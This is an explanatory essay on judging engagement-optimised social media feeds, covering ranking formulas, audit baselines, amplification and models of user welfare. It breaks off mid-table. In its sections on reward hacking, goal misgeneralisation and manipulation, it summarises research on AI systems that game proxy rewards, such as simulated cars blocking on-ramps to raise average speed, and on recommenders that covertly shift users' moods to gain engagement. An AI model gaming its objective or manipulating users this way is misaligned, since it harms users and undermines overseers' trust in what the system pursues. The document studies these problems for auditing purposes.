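# Judging engagement-optimised recommender systems without an agreed standard of user welfare

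## How engagement-ranked feeds work and what an audit compares them with

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as films, products or job adverts, for each user of an online service. On social media the items are mostly posts and videos, and the ordered list that a user scrolls through is the feed. Most large platforms order the feed mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop with platform staff and academics. Engagement means the actions that a platform records when a user sees an item, such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and time spent watching. The companies usually describe the purpose of their feeds differently, for example as bringing friends together or giving people time they will not regret. Outsiders who examine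 a feed have to judge whether it behaves well or badly, usually without an agreed measure of whether users are better off.

A user of X (formerly Twitter) might see a press release from a politician she cannot stand and argue with it in the replies. X's ranking software counts replies as engagement, so it shows her more posts of that kind, and she argues with those too. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) described this loop in a news story about a study of users' values and their replies. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that staff had known angry replies led people to see more such content. Elon Musk, who owns X, had earlier admitted a similar weakness in a post that Outlook India's *'We're Currently Not Smart Enough'* reproduced. He wrote that the algorithm treats interaction with content as a sign that people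 want more of it, and cannot detect when someone forwarded a post out of outrage.

Until someone specifies what a feed is supposed to achieve, it is defensible to say that it is working, failing or neither. Suppose the software predicts that a user will reply to a post, and she does, getting into an argument. The feed has succeeded by the measure its engineers built into it. She may feel worse for the rest of the evening or she may enjoy the argument, but the logged reply looks the same in both cases. If the company has promised her a worthwhile hour, the feed may also be failing to provide it, though that promise appears nowhere in the code.

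### From a pool of posts to a feed

Platforms select items in stages because the available pool can run to billions, far too many to score for every user. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes the usual sequence, in which platforms remove items that break the rules, pick out plausible candidates, rank them, and then reorder them for secondary aims such as variety. X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed with a description of each stage, so readers can trace a single request through the process.

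When the user opens the app, the system loads her recent engagement history and the list of accounts she follows. It gathers candidates from recent posts by those accounts and from the rest of the network. To search the rest of the network, a retrieval model represents the user and each post as a list of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match hers. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and anything from accounts she has blocked or muted. Arvind Narayanan points out in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that the candidate step can be rough because it only has to cut the pool to a few hundred posts, which a slower and more careful model then ranks.

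That model estimates, for every remaining post, the probability of each action the user might take. X's version covers liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering and following the author, and also blocking, muting and reporting. The estimates rest mostly on past behaviour, on how people who resemble this user engaged with posts that resemble this one. A formula then combines them into a single number:

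score(u, p) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, p)

Here u is the user, p is the post, and a ranges over the possible actions. P(a | u, p) is the predicted probability that the user takes action a when shown the post, and wₐ is the weight on that action. A large weight on replies raises the ranking of any post likely to draw a reply, whatever the reply contains. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights on X, so a post that the user is likely to report ranks lower.

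The formula's probabilities are forecasts that can be checked against later behaviour, but somebody has to choose the weights. No amount of data about likes and replies can settle how many likes a reply is worth, because that depends on what the total is meant to represent. Some platforms make this choice at an earlier step. Moehring and colleagues describe systems in which predefined rules assign a value to each type of past action and a neural network learns to predict that value directly. The choice is then built into the training labels, where an outsider will have more trouble finding it.

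X's code then lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, sorts the list and keeps the top posts. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and gore. Other platforms make many more adjustments, and Cunningham and colleagues say that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms or context-dependent changes to the weights. Although the weighted sum is the core of the system, an auditor cannot work out what the feed will show from it alone.

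The platform logs what a user does as she scrolls and uses the log as training data. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) formalise this loop in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*. At time t, the system uses the data Dₜ, which holds the interaction histories of all users, to present a set of recommendations Aₜ. The user gives feedback Oₜ, which depends on her true initial preferences, her own history with the system and possibly what other users have done. The pair (Aₜ, Oₜ) is added to the data, and the next recommendations depend on the enlarged set. Her true preferences are unobserved in this model. The platform has only her feedback, and only on items it has shown her. If it never offers her gardening videos, it can't infer from her lack of feedback on them whether she would like them.

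### Three reasons why a feed changes

A month later, the same user may see a noticeably different feed. One possible reason is that the model has learned from her responses. On X this can happen without retraining, because the ranking model takes her recent engagement history as an input. According to Social Media Today, that history covers the last 128 posts she engaged with. Retraining on all users' logs changes the predictions more slowly and for everyone. Changes that result from learning from users' responses are usually called adaptive behaviour.

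Staff may also have changed the weights. Bier said in August 2026 that, a month earlier, the team had given the reply predictor a fifteenfold boost for posts by friends, and he credited the change with a large drop in ragebait (posts that provoke anger to draw engagement). Facebook gave reshares a heavy weight in its "meaningful social interactions" metric, introduced in 2018, then cut that weight in 2020 after staff noticed that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Staff made these changes because they disliked what the system was producing; no model learned them.

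Users also change in response to their feeds. A user who argues in replies may stop because she has noticed how it affects her feed, or she may come to enjoy arguing. The people who write the posts adapt faster, since their income can depend on reach. Narayanan quotes a former social media producer who describes deliberately posting divisive material to collect comments. If posts become harsher in response to a model's weights, the feed will become harsher even though the weights stay the same.

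In practice the three causes are hard to separate. An auditor who finds more hostile posts in June than in January can't yet tell whether the model, the staff or the public caused the change. Narayanan is wary of explanations that attribute negativity on Twitter either to its users or to an algorithm that rewards it, and thinks most of these effects emerge from the interaction. He adds that researchers are not close to observing the feedback loops fully, partly because they lack access to the platforms. That seems right, and it limits what anyone can conclude from watching a feed over time. This matters most for assigning blame, since a company can reverse a bad weight much faster than a habit its users have picked up.

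### What the code maximises and what the company promises

The written objective of a recommender is the quantity that its builders actually set it to maximise, usually a weighted sum of predicted actions like the one above. It is easy to confuse with other things a company pursues. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels on which a platform can be said to "maximise" something:

- the topline goals of the company or a team, such as revenue or the number of daily users
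- team goals over six to twelve months, which staff check against a held-back group of users who never received the new features
- the metrics that decide whether to launch a change, from tests of a week or two
- the terms inside the ranking function

The written objective belongs to the last level. A platform can truthfully say that it cares about long-run quality, the top of this list, even though its ranking function contains little besides clicks and replies.

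A stated goal is what the company publicly says the system is for. With "meaningful social interactions", Facebook said it wanted to show fewer posts from media and brands and more from friends and family. Narayanan reconstructed the formula from the company's descriptions and leaked documents. The system computed a weighted sum of predicted interactions, then adjusted it by how close the user was to the poster. He argues that if users engaged more with friends than with brands, the model would have learned this from the data without the adjustment. He reads the adjustment as an attempt to build in the stated goal by hand, even if that lowered short-term engagement, in the hope of long-term satisfaction that the algorithm could not measure.

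A welfare objective is a measure of how well off users are, defined independently of engagement and of the company's goals. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, give one version for systems that suggest places to go, based on whether accepting the recommendation leaves the user better off than the alternatives would have. They turn this into two tests. The first is whether the outing's benefit is likely to outweigh the time, money and effort it takes. The second is how far the outing falls short of the best option the user could have chosen. A suggestion can pass the first test and fail the second. Similarly, an hour on a feed may be pleasant but still worse than the book the user would otherwise have read. *Better Feeds* proposes a different standard called long-term user value, meaning outcomes that fit a person's deliberate,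 forward-looking preferences and aspirations over her impulsive ones. The two definitions overlap but are not the same.

Platforms have practical reasons for leaving welfare aside. A ranking system must decide what to show one person at one moment, and Narayanan argues that there is no good way to connect such a small decision to its long-term effect. Engagement, however, can be measured immediately for every post. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that most social media revenue comes from advertising, so a platform earns more when people stay longer and view or click on more ads. Longer visits also yield more data for targeting the ads. Engagement thus serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the one that matters. The proxy has some merit, since people who get nothing from an app tend to leave it.

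Measures of welfare lack these advantages. Surveys cover only a small fraction of users and posts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. Launch tests also last only a week or two. Narayanan imagines a user who enjoys an app for six months, then realises that it has done her no lasting good. By then the company has made many changes, and it cannot tell which of them drove her away unless it kept a comparison group for the whole period, which it does only for a few important decisions. Harms to society are even harder to measure. An experiment that compares two groups of users assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other, but damage to public debate affects both groups, as well as people who never use the platform.

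Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop said they also used surveys about individual items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth the user's time. Such surveys gather stated preferences, which are what a user says she wants when asked. Revealed preferences are what an observer infers she wants from what she does. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, follow common usage and treat optimising for engagement and optimising for revealed preferences as the same thing.

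The two kinds of preference are less distinct than their names suggest. Moehring and colleagues class purchases and keyword searches as "stated" preferences, although both are actions, and they warn that comments are an ambiguous signal because people comment on things they like and things they hate. Neither kind is the same as welfare. Uğurel and Yabe list temptation and habit among the reasons choices mislead, and survey answers can also be mistaken.

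### Audits, baselines and amplification

An audit is a structured examination of a system's behaviour or controls by someone outside the team that runs it. Some auditors read code or company records, and many observe what the feed delivers. For an audit that makes causal claims, Sharma and colleagues require the auditor to name the intervention (what changes), the outcome (what the auditor looks at afterwards) and the measure that turns the outcome into a number. An auditor could meet this requirement by asking "If this user replies to ten angry posts, how does the share of angry posts in her next hundred recommendations change?", but not by asking "Does the feed promote anger?"

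Most claims about a feed also need a baseline, an alternative feed to compare it with. Auditors commonly use a reverse-chronological feed, often limited to accounts the user follows. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with such a baseline. In a more recent experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), the control group also saw the newest posts first.

A chronological feed is an appealing baseline because it involves no guess about the user, but it is still a design that favours some accounts over others. Moehring and colleagues note that it rewards spam-like behaviour, since whoever posts most often appears most often. Narayanan observes that, like engagement ranking, it favours those who already have a large reach. A service where following accounts plays no part has no feed of followed accounts to use as a baseline. The label "chronological" can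 also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues say that the "chronological" feeds in platforms' long experiments typically keep some quality filters and diversity rules, while the ranked feeds they are compared with use many terms besides predicted engagement. Such comparisons do not isolate the effect of engagement ranking, though people often cite them as if they did.

Amplification is how much more often a kind of content appears in the audited feed than in the baseline. If angry posts make up a larger share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one, the ranked feed amplifies them relative to that baseline, though a different baseline could give a different result. Any meaningful ranking amplifies some content, and because a screen holds a limited number of posts, it must show less of something else. AI as Normal Technology's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?*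 accordingly calls it inevitable that recommendation algorithms amplify some speech and suppress other speech. An amplification figure describes the difference between two feeds. To call that difference good or bad, the auditor needs a reference objective, which is the standard used to judge performance. The standard is prespecified if the auditor sets it before seeing the results it will be used to judge.

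### Four judgements of one feed

Audits often use four standards, each of which leads to a separate judgement: performance on the written objective, fit with the stated goal, effect on user welfare, and legal compliance. These names are descriptions, not established terms.

A feed that keeps showing posts to an angry user may perform very well on its written objective. Checking this requires the objective, including its weights, and evidence on whether the ranking collects more of the weighted actions than another ranking would. It doesn't require any measure of well-being. Some computer scientists would call this reward hacking, which roughly means scoring high on the written objective while undermining the purpose behind it, but the term fits only if someone can say what the purpose was.

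To judge whether a feed fits its stated goal, an auditor compares the feed with what the company said it was for. This works only if the goal is specific enough that a feed could fail to meet it. "Meaningful" interactions could include a furious exchange with a stranger, unless the company has also said, as Facebook did, that it meant interactions with friends and family. A company can also restate its goal after the fact so that the same feed fits it better.

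Neither of these is enough to judge a user's welfare. The auditor must also say what being well off consists of, and compare how the user fares under this feed with how she would fare under another feed or none. Our arguer's replies don't provide this, and her complaints about the app provide only part of it.

Legal compliance depends on what a legislature has required. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, has rules on the design of recommender systems and on what companies must disclose about them. A platform could break a disclosure rule even if its users are content, and a feed that makes people miserable may be legal.

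## Definitions: which judgements of a recommender need a reference objective

An auditor needs no reference objective to report that a feed predicts replies accurately or amplifies angry posts. Labels such as "reward hacking", "misaligned" or "bad" do require one, because they compare the feed with what it should have achieved. People who use these labels often don't state the standard they are applying, and the same change to a feed can fit a label under one standard but not under another.

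### Three feeds with different winners

Suppose a platform tries three versions of its feed on similar groups of users. It records how long users stay, asks them what share of that time they do not regret, and gives them a wellbeing questionnaire, scored so that the group on feed 1 has a score of zero. The table shows invented results.

| | Feed 1 | Feed 2 | Feed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 30 | 50 | 40 |
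| Share of time not regretted | 80% | 50% | 75% |
| Unregretted minutes a day | 24 | 25 | 30 |
| Wellbeing score | 0 | −0.2 | −0.05 |

Suppose the written objective is minutes, the stated goal is time users do not regret (similar to X's stated aim of "unregretted user-seconds"), and the welfare objective is the wellbeing score. Feed 2 then ranks first on the written objective, feed 3 on the stated goal and feed 1 on welfare. The stated goal is also ambiguous. It could mean total unregretted minutes, as assumed here, or the share of time that users do not regret, in which case feed 1 ranks first.

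People spend ten minutes longer on feed 2 than on feed 3. They spend fifteen more minutes that they regret and five fewer that they don't.

### Reward hacking

The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation, so each of the three feeds is a policy. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under reward function R₁, and J₂(π) for the total under R₂. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ for which

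J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If R₁ is the proxy and R₂ the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If minutes are the proxy and unregretted minutes the true reward, moving from feed 3 to feed 2 is reward hacking, because minutes rise from 40 to 50 while unregretted minutes fall from 30 to 25. Moving from feed 1 to feed 2 is not reward hacking, because unregretted minutes also rise, from 24 to 25. If wellbeing is the true reward instead, moving from feed 1 to feed 2 is also reward hacking, although feed 2 is the same.

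A proxy can leave things out and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. If it counts only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. Roughly, omissions are harmless when everything omitted together matters less than any single thing the proxy counts. Few people would say this condition holds for a ranking formula that counts likes and ignores users' sleep.

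Skalse and colleagues proved that, across the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward. The only exception is when the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score. The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

The three feeds show why random choices matter. Suppose a crude proxy gives feed 1 no points and feeds 2 and 3 one point each. No switch among the three feeds both raises this proxy and lowers the true reward, unregretted minutes. But if the platform tosses a coin for each user to assign feed 1 or feed 3, the mixture earns an average of half a point and 27 unregretted minutes. Replacing it with feed 2 raises the proxy to one point and cuts the unregretted minutes to 25.

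The result is more favourable for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that if at least two of the policies behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a copy of its ranking of the policies. This applies to an auditor comparing three fixed feeds. A platform that continually adjusts its ranking for each user is closer to the less favourable case. The theorem also shows only that some safe proxy exists, and minutes is not one for these feeds.

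Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since a pair counts as hackable if it allows a harmful switch, even one the learning process may never find. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that almost every realistic proxy counts as hackable under this definition, though their summary of the earlier result leaves out the finite case. They also want a threshold, because a mediocre outcome is not necessarily a hacked one.

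Their definition starts from a base policy, such as the way people already behave or the system already in use. Under that policy, the proxy must correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur. This excludes reward functions that were never sensible stand-ins, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

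J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which is associated with shorter commutes when people drive normally. The cars optimised for the proxy blocked the on-ramps, which let traffic already on the highway move freely while everyone else waited. The median true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380.

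Under this definition, the verdict on a feed depends on where the platform started. If the platform optimises minutes and arrives at feed 2, it has hacked the reward relative to feed 3 but not relative to feed 1. An auditor therefore needs a base policy as well as a true reward. Two auditors who agree about what users want may still disagree because one compares the feed with last year's version and the other with a chronological list. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* calls the base policy a "reference policy", but it supplies only the threshold, and something else has to determine how much each feed is worth.

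Laidlaw and colleagues do show that a designer can get some protection without knowing the true reward in full. They prove that

(J(π, R) − J(π_base, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [ (J(π, R̃) − J(π_base, R̃)) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²) ].

Here R̃ is the proxy, r is its correlation with the true reward under the base policy, and the two σ terms are standard deviations under that policy. The χ² term measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the old one. The bound applies only to policies that stay within situations and actions the base policy sometimes reaches. If r is 0.5 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the bound guarantees that the true reward improves as long as χ² is below 4/3. A platform could estimate r by surveying users of its existing feed, then limit how far a new ranking departs from that feed. The survey answers would then stand in for the true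 reward, and someone would still have to choose the question.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, adds a condition about causes. It defines reward hacking as adaptive optimisation selecting a program because its test results benefit from a gap, either between the stated requirements and what the stakeholders intended or between the model of the environment and the real world. On this definition, the reason the platform moved from feed 3 to feed 2 matters. If the ranking software made the change because regretted minutes count in full, that is reward hacking. If managers chose feed 2 to please an advertiser, users lose the same five unregretted minutes, but it is not reward hacking because nothing exploited a gap.

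### A good objective and a wrongly learned goal

A system can also go wrong when its written objective is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a video game in which only reaching a coin earned reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call the training reward the "intended objective" and the goal the agent appears to pursue the "behavioural objective". Goal misgeneralisation occurs when conditions change and the agent acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to optimise a different objective. In this game, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

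For goal misgeneralisation, the reference objective is the reward used in training, which exists in writing. A feed that provokes arguments and collects more replies than any alternative is not an example if its builders trained it to collect replies, because it is doing what it was trained to do. An example would be a model that a company trains to choose videos users will rate highly, using data in which people mostly finish the videos they like. In a new country, people leave videos playing while they cook. The model keeps picking videos that people finish, and their ratings fall. To detect this, the auditor needs ratings from the new country, but no general theory of welfare.

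The label is harder to apply to real feeds than this suggests. Ranking models learn largely from logged examples, and Langosco and colleagues say that in such supervised learning, failures of goals are difficult to tell from failures of capability. A training reward may also not settle which behaviour is right once conditions change. In another of their experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze was then offered a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralisation *if* the designers wanted lines and not gems, but the training reward alone is consistent with either aim.

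Both kinds of fault can be present at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, so auditors need a way to locate the mismatch. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, set out three levels of specification:

- The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of the objective that fully matches the designer's wishes.
- The design specification is the objective that the designer actually builds in.
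- The revealed specification is what the system does once people use it.

For a robot that moves a mug, the ideal specification includes not breaking anything, the design specification may be a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects, and the revealed specification is what actually happens to those objects. For a feed, the design specification corresponds to the written objective. The ideal specification is close to the stated goal, but they can differ because a company may publicly promise something its designers do not want.

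Rudner and Toner give social media as an example of a mismatch. Models trained for engagement appear to have learned to serve disinformation or extremist content to some users, whereas the ideal specification "would presumably be" to maximise engagement without radicalising anyone. That ideal is Rudner and Toner's own guess, and a sensible one, but an executive who cared only about revenue might have held a different ideal. Their scheme measures a system against its designer's wishes, and they accept that a designer can be malicious or indifferent to harm, so a system can match perfectly at all three levels and still leave users worse off.

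### What "good" could mean for a feed

The philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that nothing is good or bad except as a kind of thing. We can split "this is a red book" into "this is a book" and "this is red", but we can't split "this is a big flea" the same way, because a flea is an animal and it would follow that a big flea is a big animal. Geach thought "good" worked like "big". On his view, "this feed is good" is incomplete without a noun such as "advertising medium", "pastime" or "way to keep up with friends". Turp argues in *Goodness* that this sort of evaluation requires first understanding the kind of thing being evaluated, and that artefacts are the clearest examples.

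The main advantage of this position is that it doesn't need a written specification. A knife that won't cut is a bad knife, whatever its maker claimed. Feeds are harder to judge this way because owners, advertisers and users want them for different things. The name "recommender" arguably implies that the system should suggest what suits the recipient, as a friend does when she recommends a restaurant. But Geach also discussed words that undercut the noun they modify, such as "forged" in "forged banknote", and a cynic could say the same about "recommended for you". Some philosophers also doubt that "good" always needs a noun. If they are right, it makes sense to call the misery that a feed causes simply bad.

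Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) to management, used the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". An article in Quality Digest quotes him as saying that a good observer will infer a system's purpose from its actions, and adds that there is no point in claiming a purpose that the system consistently fails to achieve. This is a sensible way to judge mission statements. If a feed has for years led users to spend hours they regret, and its owners have not changed it, their claims to value time well spent deserve little credit.

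Taken literally, however, the slogan implies that no system can fail. Feed 2 produces 25 regretted minutes a day, so producing them is its purpose, and it succeeds. It also sells advertisements, spreads news and starts arguments, and the observer still has to decide which of these effects counts as the purpose. *James Corbett on Cybernetics* (2026), a blog post, objects that the slogan suits goal-seeking systems that are functioning properly, but becomes polemics when people apply it to something as loose as "the education system". That seems fair, although judging whether a system is functioning properly requires the standard that the slogan was supposed to replace.

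An auditor can test a company's stated goal for its recommender by looking at what the company corrects. If it reverses any drop in viewing time within days but leaves a rise in users' regret untouched for years, that is good evidence of its priorities. Facebook's cut to the weight on reshares is a different kind of evidence, because staff made it after seeing the weight's effects. These corrections show what the owners want, but users may want something else.

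A sceptic could argue that without a specification, an auditor can only describe a recommender, not find fault with it. *A logical framework to model software development by multiple agents* (2022) explains the difference between a description and a specification: scientists revise a theory when it conflicts with the world, whereas engineers revise a program when it conflicts with its specification. Nobody has specified how many angry posts a feed should contain, so on this view an auditor who finds a surprising number has learned something about the feed but has not found a fault in it.

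But specifications can be wrong too. The same paper acknowledges that engineers sometimes revise the specification and leave the program alone, which would make little sense if the specification were the final standard. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) says there is no way to prove that a specification is what you want, and asks "what standard would you judge it against?" People can have a standard without being able to prove that it is right, so this question, which the sceptic might welcome, doesn't show that they have none. They routinely discover that they asked for the wrong thing. The sceptic has a stronger case about claims of malfunction, because calling feed 2 broken does require some account of what it should do.

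Calling a recommender harmful does not require an account of its objective from its designers. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes users whom a platform's design and recommendations induce to stay when they do not want to. It counts this as harm even when all they lose is the chance to do the laundry, and notes that the losses can add up to years. A feed can make someone sleep badly whatever objective is written in its code. A claim of harm does need some standard of welfare, because judging that someone is worse off overall means weighing the lost sleep against whatever she enjoyed, and comparing her with how she would otherwise have fared. But that standard need not be complete or come from the platform.

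The three feeds illustrate the point about completeness. Let U be unregretted minutes, W the wellbeing score, and k the number of daily unregretted minutes that one point of wellbeing is worth. An auditor could score each feed as

S = U + kW.

Feed 1 scores 24, feed 2 scores 25 − 0.2k, and feed 3 scores 30 − 0.05k. Feed 3 scores higher than feed 2 for any k of zero or more. People who disagree strongly about how much wellbeing matters can therefore agree that moving from feed 3 to feed 2 hurts users, provided they accept these two measures as the ones that matter. The ranking of feeds 1 and 3 depends on k, since feed 3 scores higher if k is below 120 and feed 1 scores higher if k is above it.

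### Standards chosen after the results

Somebody has to decide the value of k, and it matters whether they do so before or after seeing that 120 is the tipping point. It also matters whether a value already existed for them to find. Sometimes a standard exists but nobody has written it down. The engineers may share a clear idea of what their feed is for, or nearly all its users may agree that an evening was wasted if they spent it on the feed after trying not to. An auditor can recover such a standard by asking people and reading old documents. Laidlaw and colleagues treat the "true reward" in their definition as this kind of standard, real but unknown to the optimiser.

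In other cases there is no shared objective to recover. According to *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, stated requirements can depart from stakeholders' intent through omission, ambiguity, conflict or change. Interviews can repair an omission, but not a conflict in which one user would give up 200 unregretted minutes for a point of wellbeing and another would give up only 50. No single k fits both users. The auditor can pick one, take an average or report the results for each user separately, but she should present whichever she does as her own choice.

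If she chooses the standard after seeing the table, she can make any feed win. The company's lawyer can defend feed 2 by pointing to minutes, and a campaigner can attack feed 3 by pointing to wellbeing. Both may quote accurate numbers, but their verdicts no longer depend on the evidence, because if the results had been different, each would have chosen a different standard and reached the same conclusion.

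Chance makes this problem worse when an auditor measures many outcomes. Suppose she measures twenty independent outcomes, none of which the feed affects, and treats a result as real if it would arise by luck only 5% of the time. The probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If she then declares that the outcome with the false alarm was the important one, her report will appear to show a real effect. A larger sample makes each estimate more precise, but it doesn't lower the false alarm rate at the same 5% threshold. She would also still have to choose among standards even if every estimate were exact.

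Prespecification deals with both problems, but a platform can fix minutes of use as its standard years in advance and still be measuring the wrong thing. An auditor can also find a serious harm that nobody thought to list, and it would be wrong to ignore it for that reason. She can label the finding as unplanned and look for the harm again in new data. She can also publish every measure she took, so that readers can see whether the verdict depends on the one she emphasised.

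Researchers who build artificial environments can avoid most of this. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small simulated worlds for testing agents. Each has a performance function that is separate from the reward and hidden from the agent, so the designers can check a failure against both and see whether the reward was at fault. The equivalent for a feed would be a welfare measure that the platform agreed to in advance and kept out of the ranking formula.

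### Assessing manipulation with part of the evidence

An auditor can start much of the work of assessing manipulation without an agreed measure of user welfare. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break manipulation down into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Only harm requires the auditor to say whether a user is better or worse off.

A recommender has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking for such incentives by drawing a diagram of how the system's actions, the user's state and the reward affect one another. If a path leads from the choice of posts to the reward through the user's later moods or preferences, the system could raise its reward by changing them. A recommender that maximises the sum of future engagement has such a path, since a user who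 becomes easier to engage will produce more engagement later. A recommender that maximises only the next response has less scope for this, though it may still learn that angry posts get quick replies. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning can push even this kind of system towards long-term influence. An auditor can investigate all of this from the objective and the training set-up.

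A system may never learn to exploit an incentive, so Carroll and colleagues use "intent" for cases in which one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They state that the term implies nothing about minds or moral status, and that designers remain responsible. One test they discuss is whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In a simulation, an auditor could make users stop replying to angry posts and start replying to sad ones. If the feed switched to sad posts, that would suggest it was pursuing replies systematically rather than favouring anger by accident. But there is no agreed way to measure intent, and most of the proposals require access to the system's internals.

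Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. When a person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she does not. The auditor can ask users what they think the feed is doing, though many will guess wrong and some will agree with whatever the question suggests. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that a guilt trip is manipulative even when the victim can see exactly what is going on, so covertness is a useful sign of manipulation but a poor strict requirement.

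To assess harm, the auditor has to compare the user with how she would have been without the recommender's influence. Comparing her with her earlier self doesn't work, because people change anyway, often for the better, for instance by learning from the news. Researchers have tried to estimate how preferences would shift in the absence of a recommender, but they have to decide whether "absence" means random posts, a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app at all. Even with a baseline, someone has to decide which changes are bad. A user might have become more politically extreme without the feed, and Carroll and colleagues expect any attempt to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones to be politically fraught.

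Carroll and colleagues object to skipping this step by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, as some researchers would. They point out that a program that chooses maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. People can also ask for influence, as when someone wants a feed to get her interested in mathematics. This seems a decisive objection to dropping harm and consent altogether, but an auditor can still make useful findings without reaching a full verdict. For example, she might show that a feed gains from making users angrier and adapts its choice of posts to keep them angry, without their knowledge. That would be covert influence they had no chance to refuse, even if she couldn't prove that it made their lives worse.

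Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users about their preferences over their own future behaviour. A platform could ask a user how much time she would like to spend on it next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether she approves of how she has changed. If she asked for 20 minutes a day and spent 50, an auditor could judge the result against a standard she set beforehand. However, the platform may earn more by ignoring her answer, and Carroll and colleagues point out that respecting some such preferences would be ethically unacceptable.

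## Models of users: what engagement data can reveal about welfare

If a user says she wants to spend 20 minutes a day on a feed but spends 50, the platform logs the 50. Engineers who treat behaviour as a guide to preference will conclude that she likes long sessions. She may well like them, or she may have trouble stopping. Computer scientists and economists have built models to find out how far the logs can be used to tell which is true. They specify what makes a user better off, derive how she will behave, and ask whether someone who sees only her behaviour can infer her welfare. Nobody can do so without extra assumptions, and the models differ mainly in which assumptions they add.

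### An impulsive and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, thinking the guest loves chips, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would be fine. In the paper's model, the platform wants only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour. A company could therefore give up advertising and still harm its users in this way.

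The user in the model views items one after another, and an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of her. The impulsive self reacts first. With probability p the item appeals to it, and she moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether she stays. While it is still interested, it gains v̄ from an average item and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item it remains interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, it gains nothing from further items but still gives up W for each one.

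Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, q its span and v̄ its value. The expected length and utility of a session are

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the items she views while the reflective self is interested, and the second covers those she views afterwards because the impulsive self keeps going. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. If the expected utility is negative, she does not open it and both quantities are zero.

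If p is zero and the value of items stays fixed above W, only a rise in q can lengthen sessions, so longer sessions mean happier users and engagement works as a measure of welfare. When p is above zero, a session can also grow longer because the user finds it harder to leave.

### Identical logs and opposite welfare

In this example, two users, Ana and Beth, both have W = 1 and v̄ = 2. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from the formulas.

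| | Ana | Beth |
|---|---|---|
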